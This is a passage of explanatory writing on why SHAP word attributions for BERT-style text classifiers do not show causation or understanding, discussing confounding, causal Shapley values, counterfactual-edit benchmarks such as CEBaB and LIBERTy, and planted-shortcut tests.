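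A word with a SHAP value of zero can also affect the prediction, as in the earlier "not bad" example, where deleting "bad" reversed the score. Redundancy is probably the more common problem in long reviews. In the earlier IMDb deletion test, changing BERT's prediction required deleting about 10% of the tokens, or about 20 in a 200-token review.

### Comments that can't affect the game

SHAP values are even weaker evidence for the claim that a word causes the label, because a researcher can compute them whether the word affects the label or the label affects the word. *Reversing Causal Assumptions* (Kaeberlein and Alikhani, 2025) used 23,801 comments that fans posted on Reddit during American football games. A statistical tool estimated the team's chance of winning at the time of each comment, and a small neural network learned to predict that chance from the comment. The network's input was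 a list of numbers that a Llama language model produced from each comment, so it isn't a BERT classifier.

Among words that occurred in at least 100 comments, "terrible" and "worst" pushed the prediction toward losing, while "catch", "drive" and "kick" pushed it toward winning. The game affects the comments, not the reverse, but the attribution methods would work the same way if the comments affected the game. Kaeberlein and Alikhani make this point themselves. Models learn correlations and attributions measure the strength of those correlations, so the researcher has to supply the causal direction.

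They then infer from the attributions how winning and losing change what fans write, which is a further inference. Suppose a rare word appears in 2 of every 1,000 comments from winning fans and 1 of every 1,000 from losing fans, while a common word appears in 300 and 200. The rare word is better evidence of winning because it doubles the odds that a comment came from a winning fan, while the common word multiplies them by 1.5. But winning adds the rare word to only 1 more comment per 1,000, compared with 100 more for the common word. A word can therefore have a high attribution even if winning hardly changes how often fans use it.

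The network may also have learned little. Its mean squared error was 0.074, while guessing 0.5 every time would give 0.083 if the true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The study doesn't report the actual spread.

Many text classifiers predict a cause from its effects. A member of parliament usually belongs to a party before giving a speech, and a diner forms an opinion before writing a review and choosing its star rating. When people assign labels by reading the texts, as with many hate-speech datasets, the words do help cause the label, but SHAP still describes how the classifier responds to those words, not how the readers did.

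### Confounding by topic, author and period

A confounder influences both the words and the label, making them correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, restaurant reviews might be more favourable in summer, when diners also mention the terrace more often.

| Season | Reviews with "terrace" | Favourable | Reviews without "terrace" | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 300 | 240 (80%) | 700 | 560 (80%) |
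| Winter | 20 | 10 (50%) | 980 | 490 (50%) |
| Both | 320 | 250 (78%) | 1,680 | 1,050 (63%) |

Within each season, reviews that mention the terrace are no more favourable than the others. Over the whole year, they are favourable about 16 percentage points more often, because most of them come from summer, when reviews in general are more favourable.

A classifier that doesn't see the dates can improve its accuracy by treating "terrace" as a sign of a positive review. SHAP then correctly gives the word a positive value, and deleting it from a review may well lower the output, even though the terrace didn't affect anyone's opinion.

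Differences in topic or author can produce the same table. The two rows could separate hotel restaurants from snack bars, or one reviewer who tends to be positive and likes terraces from all the others. As we saw earlier, one speaker's habits may have had this effect in the Finnish parliament.

Comparing reviews within a season removes only confounding by season. Splitting these 2,000 reviews by four seasons, ten cuisines and fifty authors would create 2,000 groups, averaging one review each. Such comparisons also cannot remove a confounder that nobody recorded.

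### What it means for a word to be absent

SHAP compares the model's outputs with a word present and absent, so its values depend on what happens to the other words when that word is absent. Lundberg and Lee's original definition of the payoff can credit a feature the model doesn't use, because each visible feature changes what the hidden ones are expected to be. To make the calculation feasible, they treated the features as independent, which ignores the correlations between them.

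Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this shortcut is the right method. They distinguish a real object's feature from the value fed into the algorithm. Changing that value doesn't change the object or the other inputs. To find out what one input does, a researcher should therefore set it and let the others vary as they usually do. This method gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores.

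Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Shapley Values* that breaking the correlations between features ignores how those features affect one another in the world. They use a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. With correlations broken, both days get nearly the same explanation, mostly temperature, even though season affects temperature and 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

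Causal Shapley values use a different payoff, the expected output if someone set the visible features in the world and let those changes affect the other features. Season therefore gets credit for its indirect effect through temperature.

An invented example shows how the definitions differ for words. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "twist" and 0 otherwise, and ignores "plot". Half of all reviews contain "twist", but 90% of those with "plot" do. These are the Shapley values for a review with both words:

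| Treatment of hidden words | If writing "plot" leads people to write "twist" | If the film's genre leads people to write both |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition | plot 0.2, twist 0.3 | plot 0.2, twist 0.3 |
| Correlations broken (Janzing and colleagues) | plot 0, twist 0.5 | plot 0, twist 0.5 |
| Causal (Heskes and colleagues) | plot 0.2, twist 0.3 | plot 0, twist 0.5 |

In the example with values of 0.2 and 0.3, showing "plot" alone raises the expected output by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, and showing it after "twist" adds nothing. The value for "plot" is the average of these two effects, 0.2. If the two words occur together because of genre, making someone write "plot" wouldn't make "twist" more likely, so the causal value for "plot" is zero.

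Janzing and colleagues make only one causal assumption, that the inputs determine the output. Their method needs examples of which words occur together to fill in the hidden words, but it works without knowing why those words occur together. SHAP for BERT doesn't need these examples because it replaces hidden words with placeholders.

The method of Heskes and colleagues requires at least a partial causal order, which specifies which features can affect which others. For features that the order doesn't rank relative to each other, it also requires knowing whether they are dependent because of a common cause or because they affect each other. There must also be enough data to estimate the dependencies.

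Working out the causal order was manageable for a model with seven columns of dates and weather, but it is much harder for a review of a hundred tokens. Reading order is an unreliable substitute, because writers often know how a sentence will end before they begin it. If shared causes such as topic and author explain all the dependence between words, the causal values are the same as those computed with the correlations broken. The choice probably matters most for set phrases, where one word prompts the next.

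Janzing and colleagues' approach is better for learning what the classifier does with its input. Causal Shapley values would be more informative about how a writer's choices lead to the output, if anyone could supply the causal order of the words. Neither method supports the claim that a word causes the label, because both explain only the classifier's output.

### Minimal pairs, synonym swaps and CEBaB

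Editing texts and rerunning the classifier tests the editing claim directly. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect, such as "the food was average" and "the food was above average". A synonym swap changes the word but keeps the meaning. If the output falls when "patio" replaces "terrace", the classifier is responding to the particular word, not just to outdoor seating.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a large collection of such edits, called *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change how each review described the food, service, ambience or noise, while keeping everything else the same. An edit could make the description positive or negative, or remove it. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled each aspect of every text, and five gave the text an overall rating from one to five stars.

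BERT was fine-tuned to predict star ratings, using only one text from each group of related edits. The table compares how much people's ratings and BERT's predictions rose when an aspect changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Rise in people's ratings (stars) | Rise in BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

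BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as people do, and Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. But BERT responds 45% more strongly than people do to service and 37% more strongly to ambience. The human ratings came from people who read the texts, so they measure what a review conveys rather than how service affects a diner's actual experience.

People don't always make the intended edit. One review was edited once to make the ambience negative and once to remove any mention of it. The first edit read "We hated our afternoon" and the second read "We loved our afternoon". Readers gave the first one star and the second five, so the two differ in much more than ambience. For 99% of all edits, though, most readers gave the aspect the intended label. When two edits of a review had the same goal, their ratings usually differed by at most one star.

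CEBaB's main purpose was to test how well explanation methods predict the effect of an edit on BERT's output. It did not test word-level SHAP. The closest method it tested, ConceptSHAP, divides credit among concepts such as food and service, which it represents as directions in the model's internal vectors.

ConceptSHAP had an error of 1.11 on the direction of the change, where a perfect method has an error of 0 and random guesses had an error of 1.00. A simple baseline had an error of 0.61. It finds another real review with the desired aspect labels and compares BERT's outputs for the two reviews. On the size of the change, ConceptSHAP's error was 0.56, which was better than random guesses (0.67) but worse than the baseline (0.44).

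ConceptSHAP was at a disadvantage in the comparison because, unlike the baseline, it had no information about whether an edit made the food sound better or worse. That can't fully explain its result, since another method without that information had a direction error of 0.59. The result suggests caution about using Shapley values to predict the effects of edits, but it doesn't show how accurate a list of words would be.

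### What later tests found

A language model can also write the edits. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to change one aspect of a CEBaB review while keeping the confounding aspects fixed, then used the edited reviews to estimate effects on five models, including BERT. The average error was 0.30 with ChatGPT's edits, 0.28 with a smaller model trained on human edits, and 0.58 with CEBaB's baseline.

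Gat and colleagues also prove that a method based only on observed data can rank two effects in the wrong order, because a hidden confounder can reverse the true order without changing the data. SHAP runs the model on masked texts that aren't in the data, so it is unclear whether the proof applies to SHAP.

Edits written by a language model lost their advantage on a different benchmark. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) specifies causal models for three tasks: predicting violence against nurses, detecting diseases and screening job applicants. GPT-4o wrote texts from the values those models produced. To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed one value, worked out its consequences and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and invented author.

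On this benchmark, edits by a language model had an average error of 0.55, while finding similar real examples with a fine-tuned encoder had an error of 0.34. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human edits well, and CEBaB uses human edits as the correct answers.

The two benchmarks also measure somewhat different effects. In the job-applicant data, gender affects an applicant's quality label only through factors such as education and work experience. Replacing "she" with "he" tests the classifier's response to the pronoun and leaves those factors unchanged, whereas rewriting the application for an applicant of another gender can change them too.

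*LIBERTy* also distinguishes what changes the prediction from what determines the label, since the researchers know the true effects. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, responded too little to an applicant's age (0.61 compared with a true effect of 0.91) and slightly too much to race (0.72 compared with 0.64). Even a perfect explanation of that classifier would therefore be wrong about what determines the label. ConceptSHAP's explanations were also imperfect. In each of the two cases where the study lists ConceptSHAP's top three concepts, only one of them belonged in the top three.

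### SHAP on a model's internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP values with the effects of changing a model's internal activity. They used GPT-2 Small, a generative model, and a tool that splits one layer's activity into 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and used SHAP to explain the probes. Then they changed 116 of the features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

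The size of a feature's mean SHAP value correlated weakly with the size of its effect (0.26 for one probe and 0.28 for the other). The correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither was statistically significant.

The first probe is linear, so a feature's mean SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in the background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the expected difference is zero and the sign of the actual difference depends on chance. This explains the failure on direction for that probe. The raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with direction was 0.41. Word-level SHAP for BERT doesn't have it either, because it measures from a string of placeholders instead of a dataset average.

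SHAP values for individual sentences indicated direction better than averaged values did, but still not well. For active features in 100 sentences, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.09, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on 100 minimal pairs. When they added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature the edit had changed above one it hadn't in 79% of comparisons. When they deleted the sentiment word, the figure was 52%, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features, none large enough to detect.

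The paper acknowledges that its samples of features are small and that it tested only one model, layer and task. SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words, so SHAP could describe a probe perfectly and still fail this test. The study is a good reason to check the direction of an effect separately from its size, but it is only weak evidence about word rankings from BERT.

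### Testing one word from start to finish

Suppose "terrace" ranks high for "favourable" in the invented restaurant classifier. The researcher first writes down a claim that editing the reviews could refute: "Removing 'terrace' from reviews that contain it lowers the probability of 'favourable' by at least 0.03 on average."

Next, the researcher draws 100 reviews that contain the word, with at most one per author. The sample should cover both seasons and include reviews the classifier got wrong. Someone who can't see the classifier's outputs then writes four new versions of each review, and a second person checks that each version sounds natural and differs from the original only in the intended change. A language model can write the first drafts if the prompt specifies what to change and what to keep. All the outputs in the table are invented.

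| Version | Example | Probability of "favourable" | Mean change over 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | We ate on the terrace and the fish was fine. | 0.71 | |
| Word removed | We ate and the fish was fine. | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Synonym | We ate on the patio and the fish was fine. | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Different place | We ate in the bar and the fish was fine. | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| Unrelated edit | We dined on the terrace and the fish was fine. | 0.71 | 0.00 |

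If d is the mean change, s the standard deviation of the changes and n the number of reviews, an approximate 95% interval is:

d ± 1.96 × s / √n

With a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval for the average change when the word is removed runs from −0.08 to −0.04, which supports the claim. The small change for "patio" suggests that the classifier responds to outdoor seating in general. "Bar" may lower the output for some other reason, so trying several other places would be sensible. The researcher should also report how many predictions changed class, because an average drop of 0.06 may change the class of very few.

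If removing "terrace" had not changed the output despite the word's high SHAP value, the next step would be to remove it together with related words such as "sunny" and "outside". A large drop in the output would then mean that the words were redundant. Adding "on the terrace" to reviews that lack it would test whether the phrase raises the output in other contexts.

Testing the five versions of each of 100 reviews takes 500 runs of the classifier, less than a quarter of the number given by SHAP's rule of thumb for explaining a single 100-token review. Most of the work is writing and checking the edits by hand.

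None of these edits tests whether terraces make diners happier. To test that, the researcher would need to compare indoor and terrace visits to the same restaurants in the same season, ideally with diners seated at random.

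## Whether sensible top words show that the classifier understands its task

Top words such as "superb", "moving" and "excellent" for favourable film reviews don't establish that the classifier understands praise. Nor do top words such as "honestly" and the names of countries establish that it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but isn't part of what the label means.

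A modest definition of "understands" is enough for a text classifier. Its output should change when an edit changes the meaning that the label depends on, and stay about the same when an edit changes something else.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. If a classifier relies on the name of a website, a faithful list of top words puts that name first, even though it looks absurd. A list of adjectives would look more convincing, but it would misrepresent how the classifier works.

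According to Sarpong and Commey, attribution methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often fail to find the words that people marked as evidence. Someone who chooses a method because its top words make sense may therefore choose one that reflects the model less accurately.

People also misread highlighted text even when its meaning is simple. Hendrik Schuff and colleagues (2022) showed people texts in which colour indicated how important each word had been to the model, then asked them to rate that importance. Irrelevant features such as word length still influenced the ratings. Bar charts reduced some of these distortions. A ranked list avoids the colours, but readers still have their own expectations about which words should matter.

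### What a word-counting model would show

Suppose a classifier gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text. On the logit scale, adding word i to any subset S then changes the output by the same amount:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = wᵢ, so φᵢ = wᵢ

Each word's SHAP value is its weight, whatever the text. After training on film reviews, such a model would probably rank "superb" at one end and "dreadful" at the other, and the list would look as sensible as any from BERT. But the model can't tell "The ending is good, not bad" from "The ending is bad, not good", because the two sentences contain the same words.

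If a classifier does more than count words, a word's SHAP values depend on the words around it, as those of "but" did. This variation is some evidence that the classifier uses context, although sampling error and saturation also cause it. Averaging a word's values over a corpus removes the variation, which is the main difference between BERT's SHAP values and those of a model that only counts words.

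A classifier can also perform well using only simple counts. Reyes (2026), in *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, gave a logistic regression only five numbers per text: the rates of interjections, modal verbs, personal pronouns, discourse markers such as "however", and nouns with endings like "-tion". The model distinguished American political speeches from interviews with 89.0% accuracy. BERT reached 98.1% on shorter segments of such texts.

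In 2021, Pham and colleagues tested whether BERT classifiers depend on word order. They took correctly classified texts from several tasks in the GLUE benchmark and shuffled the words at random. On many of the tasks, 75% to 90% of the predictions stayed the same, whereas random guessing between two classes would preserve about half.

The experiment shows that these tasks seldom require word order, since a person could often tell from a shuffled review whether its writer liked the film. It can't show that BERT is unable to use word order. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found that BERT can. They inserted two artificial tokens into texts and made the label depend on their order. BERT learned the rule with at least 99.7% accuracy on every test set of this kind.

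A classifier can learn such a rule and still make its ordinary predictions by spotting keywords. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on news sites. It flagged 314 of 4,000 test comments as toxic, 118 of them wrongly. SHAP highlighted insults and other emotional words in the correctly flagged comments. In the wrongly flagged ones, it sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. These examples come from a few chosen comments, so they don't show how common this was. Still, a top-20 list of insults would look sensible even though more than a third of the comments the model flagged were not toxic.

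A classifier's top words can look sensible even when some of them come from text that is irrelevant to its task. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained BERT to predict how reviewers had rated a beer's palate. They attached a separate aroma review with the same rating to each palate review. When they attached aroma reviews with different ratings in a test, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5%. They didn't compute SHAP values for this model, but its top words would presumably include "great" and "awful", which wouldn't show that the model was relying partly on the aroma reviews.

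### Three methods that agree about synthetic comments

For *Ben-Misandry*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 Bengali comments in six classes, five for kinds of hostility toward men and one neutral. They fine-tuned two relatives of BERT and averaged their outputs, which gave 96.6% accuracy on 500 test comments. A linear SVM that counted short strings of characters reached 91.8%, only 24 fewer correct answers.

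The researchers used SHAP to examine a comment from the class "dominance and derailing", which covers claims of female supremacy and attempts to derail discussions of men's problems. The word "kastodi" ("custody") had the largest SHAP value. It also had the highest log-odds for the class, which measure how much more frequent a word is in that class than in the others. LIME gave the same top words as SHAP.

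Nipu and colleagues decline to infer that the model understands hostility toward men. All three methods used the same synthetic comments, so their agreement shows only that the explanations are consistent with that data. Their caution seems right, and the case for it is stronger than they make it, because log-odds come from counting words and a model that counts words would be expected to match them.

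"Custody" isn't a hostile word either, and the researchers note that it also appears in neutral comments. The vocabulary for threats includes "in jail" and "boycott", perhaps because GPT-4.1 avoids writing more violent language. The classifier may have learned how GPT-4.1 writes when prompted for each class. Finding out would require real comments.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant words to test how well attribution methods reveal shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues made three datasets 20% larger by adding texts that contained artificial tokens, and they labeled the added texts by one of three rules. In the first, a single token decided the label. In the second, that token counted only if another token was present. In the third, the order of the tokens decided the label.

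They then checked that the models used the planted tokens. Models trained on the mixed data classified nearly all the planted texts correctly, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. The table shows the share of planted tokens each method ranked in the top places for BERT on IMDb reviews, using a good configuration of each method.

| Method | One token | Token that needs another | Ordered pair |
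|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. The most similar method they tested was LIME, which found single tokens almost every time but often missed one token of a pair. LIME's score also depended on which token replaced the hidden words. On short film-review sentences with the second rule, it scored 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with BERT's mask token, which SHAP usually uses.

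In Zhou and Shah's earlier test, SHAP ranked a planted word first in 98% of cases, which suggests that it also handles single words well. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when the shortcut is spread over many words. They fine-tuned BERT on Yelp reviews with one to five stars, adding "honestly" to a share of reviews that rose with the rating, from none of the one-star reviews and 25% of the two-star reviews to all of the five-star reviews. A second version used 15 phrases with the same meaning. A third began each review with "I wrote this review in" and a place, more often a country in favourable reviews and a city in unfavourable ones.

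To measure how much the model relied on each shortcut, they reversed the pattern in a second test set, so that "honestly" appeared in all the one-star reviews and none of the five-star ones. They also averaged the SHAP values of the planted tokens in 100 ordinary test reviews.

| Planted shortcut | Mean SHAP value for five stars | F1, ordinary test | F1, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 1.579 | 0.625 | 0.314 |
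| One of 15 similar phrases | 0.332 | 0.634 | 0.431 |
| Country instead of city | 0.193 | 0.652 | 0.318 |

The country shortcut did slightly more damage than "honestly", although its mean SHAP value was only an eighth as large. This mismatch may arise partly because city names account for some of the shortcut's effect; their mean SHAP value for five stars was −0.111. SHAP may also split the credit for a long name among several tokens.

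A word ranking would make the country shortcut even harder to see. The test reviews used 46 country names, so each would appear only a few times in a sample of 100, and a frequency filter might remove it. Zhou and colleagues could average over all the countries because they had planted the names and knew which words to group.

None of the countries in the test reviews appeared in the planted training sentences. BERT must have applied the shortcut to them using information from pretraining about which words are country names. So a classifier can encode something about what words mean and still use it for a shortcut instead of its intended task.

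A shortcut can also strongly affect predictions even when it is rare. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in 0.3% of a set of film reviews and trained GPT-2, a generative model, to classify the reviews. When they inserted the name associated with bad reviews into favourable ones, accuracy on those reviews fell from 84% to 54%. An ordinary test set might contain such a name only a few times, if at all.

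Researchers compared LIME, integrated gradients and their own method by checking whether each scored a planted name higher than a random name in the same place. This is a fair test of the methods, but the researchers already knew that a name might be the problem.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without that knowledge. They planted signals in images, such as a hospital tag on X-rays. They didn't test text, and none of their four attribution methods was SHAP. The methods usually highlighted a visible tag when a model relied on it, but they often also highlighted it when a model didn't.

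The researchers also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. The median rating for a faulty model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with highlighting by SmoothGrad, a gradient method, whether or not participants had been warned. Highlighting seems to have made people less enthusiastic, but they didn't clearly reject the model. The only group that did had been warned and used a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance, and its median rating was 2.

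*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective*. It proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

A SHAP ranking of words has two advantages over these image methods. It can show words that nobody thought to check, and exact SHAP values are zero for any token the classifier ignores, which should reduce false alarms. But the reader still has to recognise a shortcut. If "honestly" ranked near the top for five-star reviews, a reader might take it as a sign of sincere enthusiasm even if it were a shortcut.

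### Odd words that are not shortcuts

It is also a mistake to treat every surprising word as a shortcut. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews rely mostly on phrases such as "3 out of 10" when a review contains one. "Out" and "10" would look strange in a list of sentiment words, but a reviewer's score is excellent evidence of their opinion.

As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, whether a feature is spurious depends on the task and its intended solution. Relying on the score is reasonable if the classifier will only ever sort reviews from that website. If the classifier is supposed to judge prose, the score is a shortcut and won't help with reviews that have no scores. The SHAP ranking is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the score is a shortcut.

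Some odd words reflect a real pattern that is narrower than the label, such as the adverbs used by one Green member of the Finnish parliament or "alcohol" in the student transcripts. These words need checking against the corpus before anyone calls them shortcuts.

*DBR* (2025), a method for making classifiers more robust, uses integrated gradients to find the tokens with the highest attributions in each text. It treats them as shortcuts because the prediction relies on them, without checking whether they are good evidence. By that definition, "excellent" would be a shortcut in a favourable review. Discouraging a model from relying on a few words may still improve it, but a high attribution doesn't show whether a word is a shortcut or good evidence.

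### Diagnosing errors on phishing emails

SHAP is more reliable when it suggests why a classifier failed. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (January 2026), Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral to separate spam and phishing from legitimate email. All three are generative models much larger than BERT. The researchers trained one version of each model only on emails from the company Enron and another on three collections with different styles.

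The researchers used SHAP to examine errors by the Gemma model trained on all three. In one error, the model classified a computer-security newsletter as legitimate, although it was labeled as spam. "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the output toward "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". After reading a few cases like this, the researchers concluded that the model treated a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy, which they attributed to the corporate style of the Enron emails.

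The explanation is useful because it is testable. If it is right, rewriting spam in a corporate style should make the model miss more of it. Without such a test, the explanation remains a reasonable reading of selected examples.

The study also explains less than its title suggests. Its SHAP examples don't cover Llama, the model that had the clearest trouble with varied data. Llama scored 0.78 when trained and tested on Enron, but 0.66 when trained and tested on the combined data. Gemma did best of the three models on the combined test, with an F1 of 0.91. The study is also inconsistent about the signs of SHAP values. It defines the payoff as the probability of spam, so words typical of spam should have positive values, yet it describes their values as strongly negative.

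### Speeches and interviews without the names

Reyes used SHAP to test whether removing topical clues makes BERT rely more on style. Reyes trained one BERT model on 3,736 segments of political speeches and interviews, and a second on the same segments with names, places, dates and numbers replaced by placeholders. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 98.1% to 97.4%, a difference of three segments out of 468.

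For each model, Reyes computed mean absolute SHAP values for four kinds of words: nominalizations, discourse markers, personal pronouns and interjections, and tested whether the values differed between speeches and interviews. All four differed significantly in the first model, but only pronouns did in the second. Reyes had expected the second model to rely more on these features, but concluded that it relied on them less and perhaps used more abstract cues instead.

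The test doesn't support that conclusion. It compares a feature's average in speeches with its average in interviews, so a model that relied heavily on pronouns in both would show no difference. The published averages are negative, which suggests that they are logarithms. Seven of the eight are higher for the second model, so if anything, the SHAP values for these words grew when the names disappeared. The result for pronouns is also weak, because its p-value of 0.026 is above the threshold of 0.0125 set by the usual correction for four tests.

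The second model's top tokens for speeches included "contra", "ceptive", "ita", "oche" and "shi". Reyes interprets such fragments as a shift toward pieces of words. A simpler explanation for the first two is that they are halves of "contraceptive" that nobody had rejoined. That word is topical, and it remains after names are removed. The other fragments may be pieces of rare words that reached the top by chance. As with the student-talk class that had no sensible words, the list's strangeness may come more from how the researcher built it than from the classifier.

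### What evidence of understanding would look like

The simplest test is to run the classifier on data from a new source. About 88% of Reyes's segments came from a single archive, the American Presidency Project, so the next step would be to test on speeches and interviews from elsewhere. The Bengali classifier would need to be tested on comments by real people. A new source helps only if the suspected shortcut no longer works there. If film reviews on another website also contain scores out of ten, a classifier that relies only on the scores will still pass. The reversed test sets with "honestly" avoid this problem, but they can be built only after someone suspects that word.

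Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, can reveal a classifier's mistakes without anyone first suspecting a particular shortcut. People who know the task make small edits to test texts, usually ones that change the correct label. For a hate-speech classifier, they might change an insult into a report of an insult. The edited texts resemble the minimal pairs described earlier, but they are used to check whether the classifier labels both versions correctly, rather than to measure the effect of one word.

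The most direct way to rule out word counting is to change a sentence's meaning while keeping its words. "The film was better than the book" and "The book was better than the film" use the same words but express opposite opinions of the film. A model that only counts words must give both sentences the same label, so it gets exactly one sentence in each pair right. Random guessing would also get half the sentences right on average, but it would get both right in about a quarter of the pairs. Researchers should therefore report the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. The pairs should use several different constructions, since a classifier could learn only one pattern, such as "better than".

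Unaveraged SHAP values can contribute to this test. In a counting model, "film" has the same logit-scale SHAP value in both sentences about the book. If its value in BERT is positive in the first sentence and negative in the second, the classifier is responding to what the sentence says about the film.
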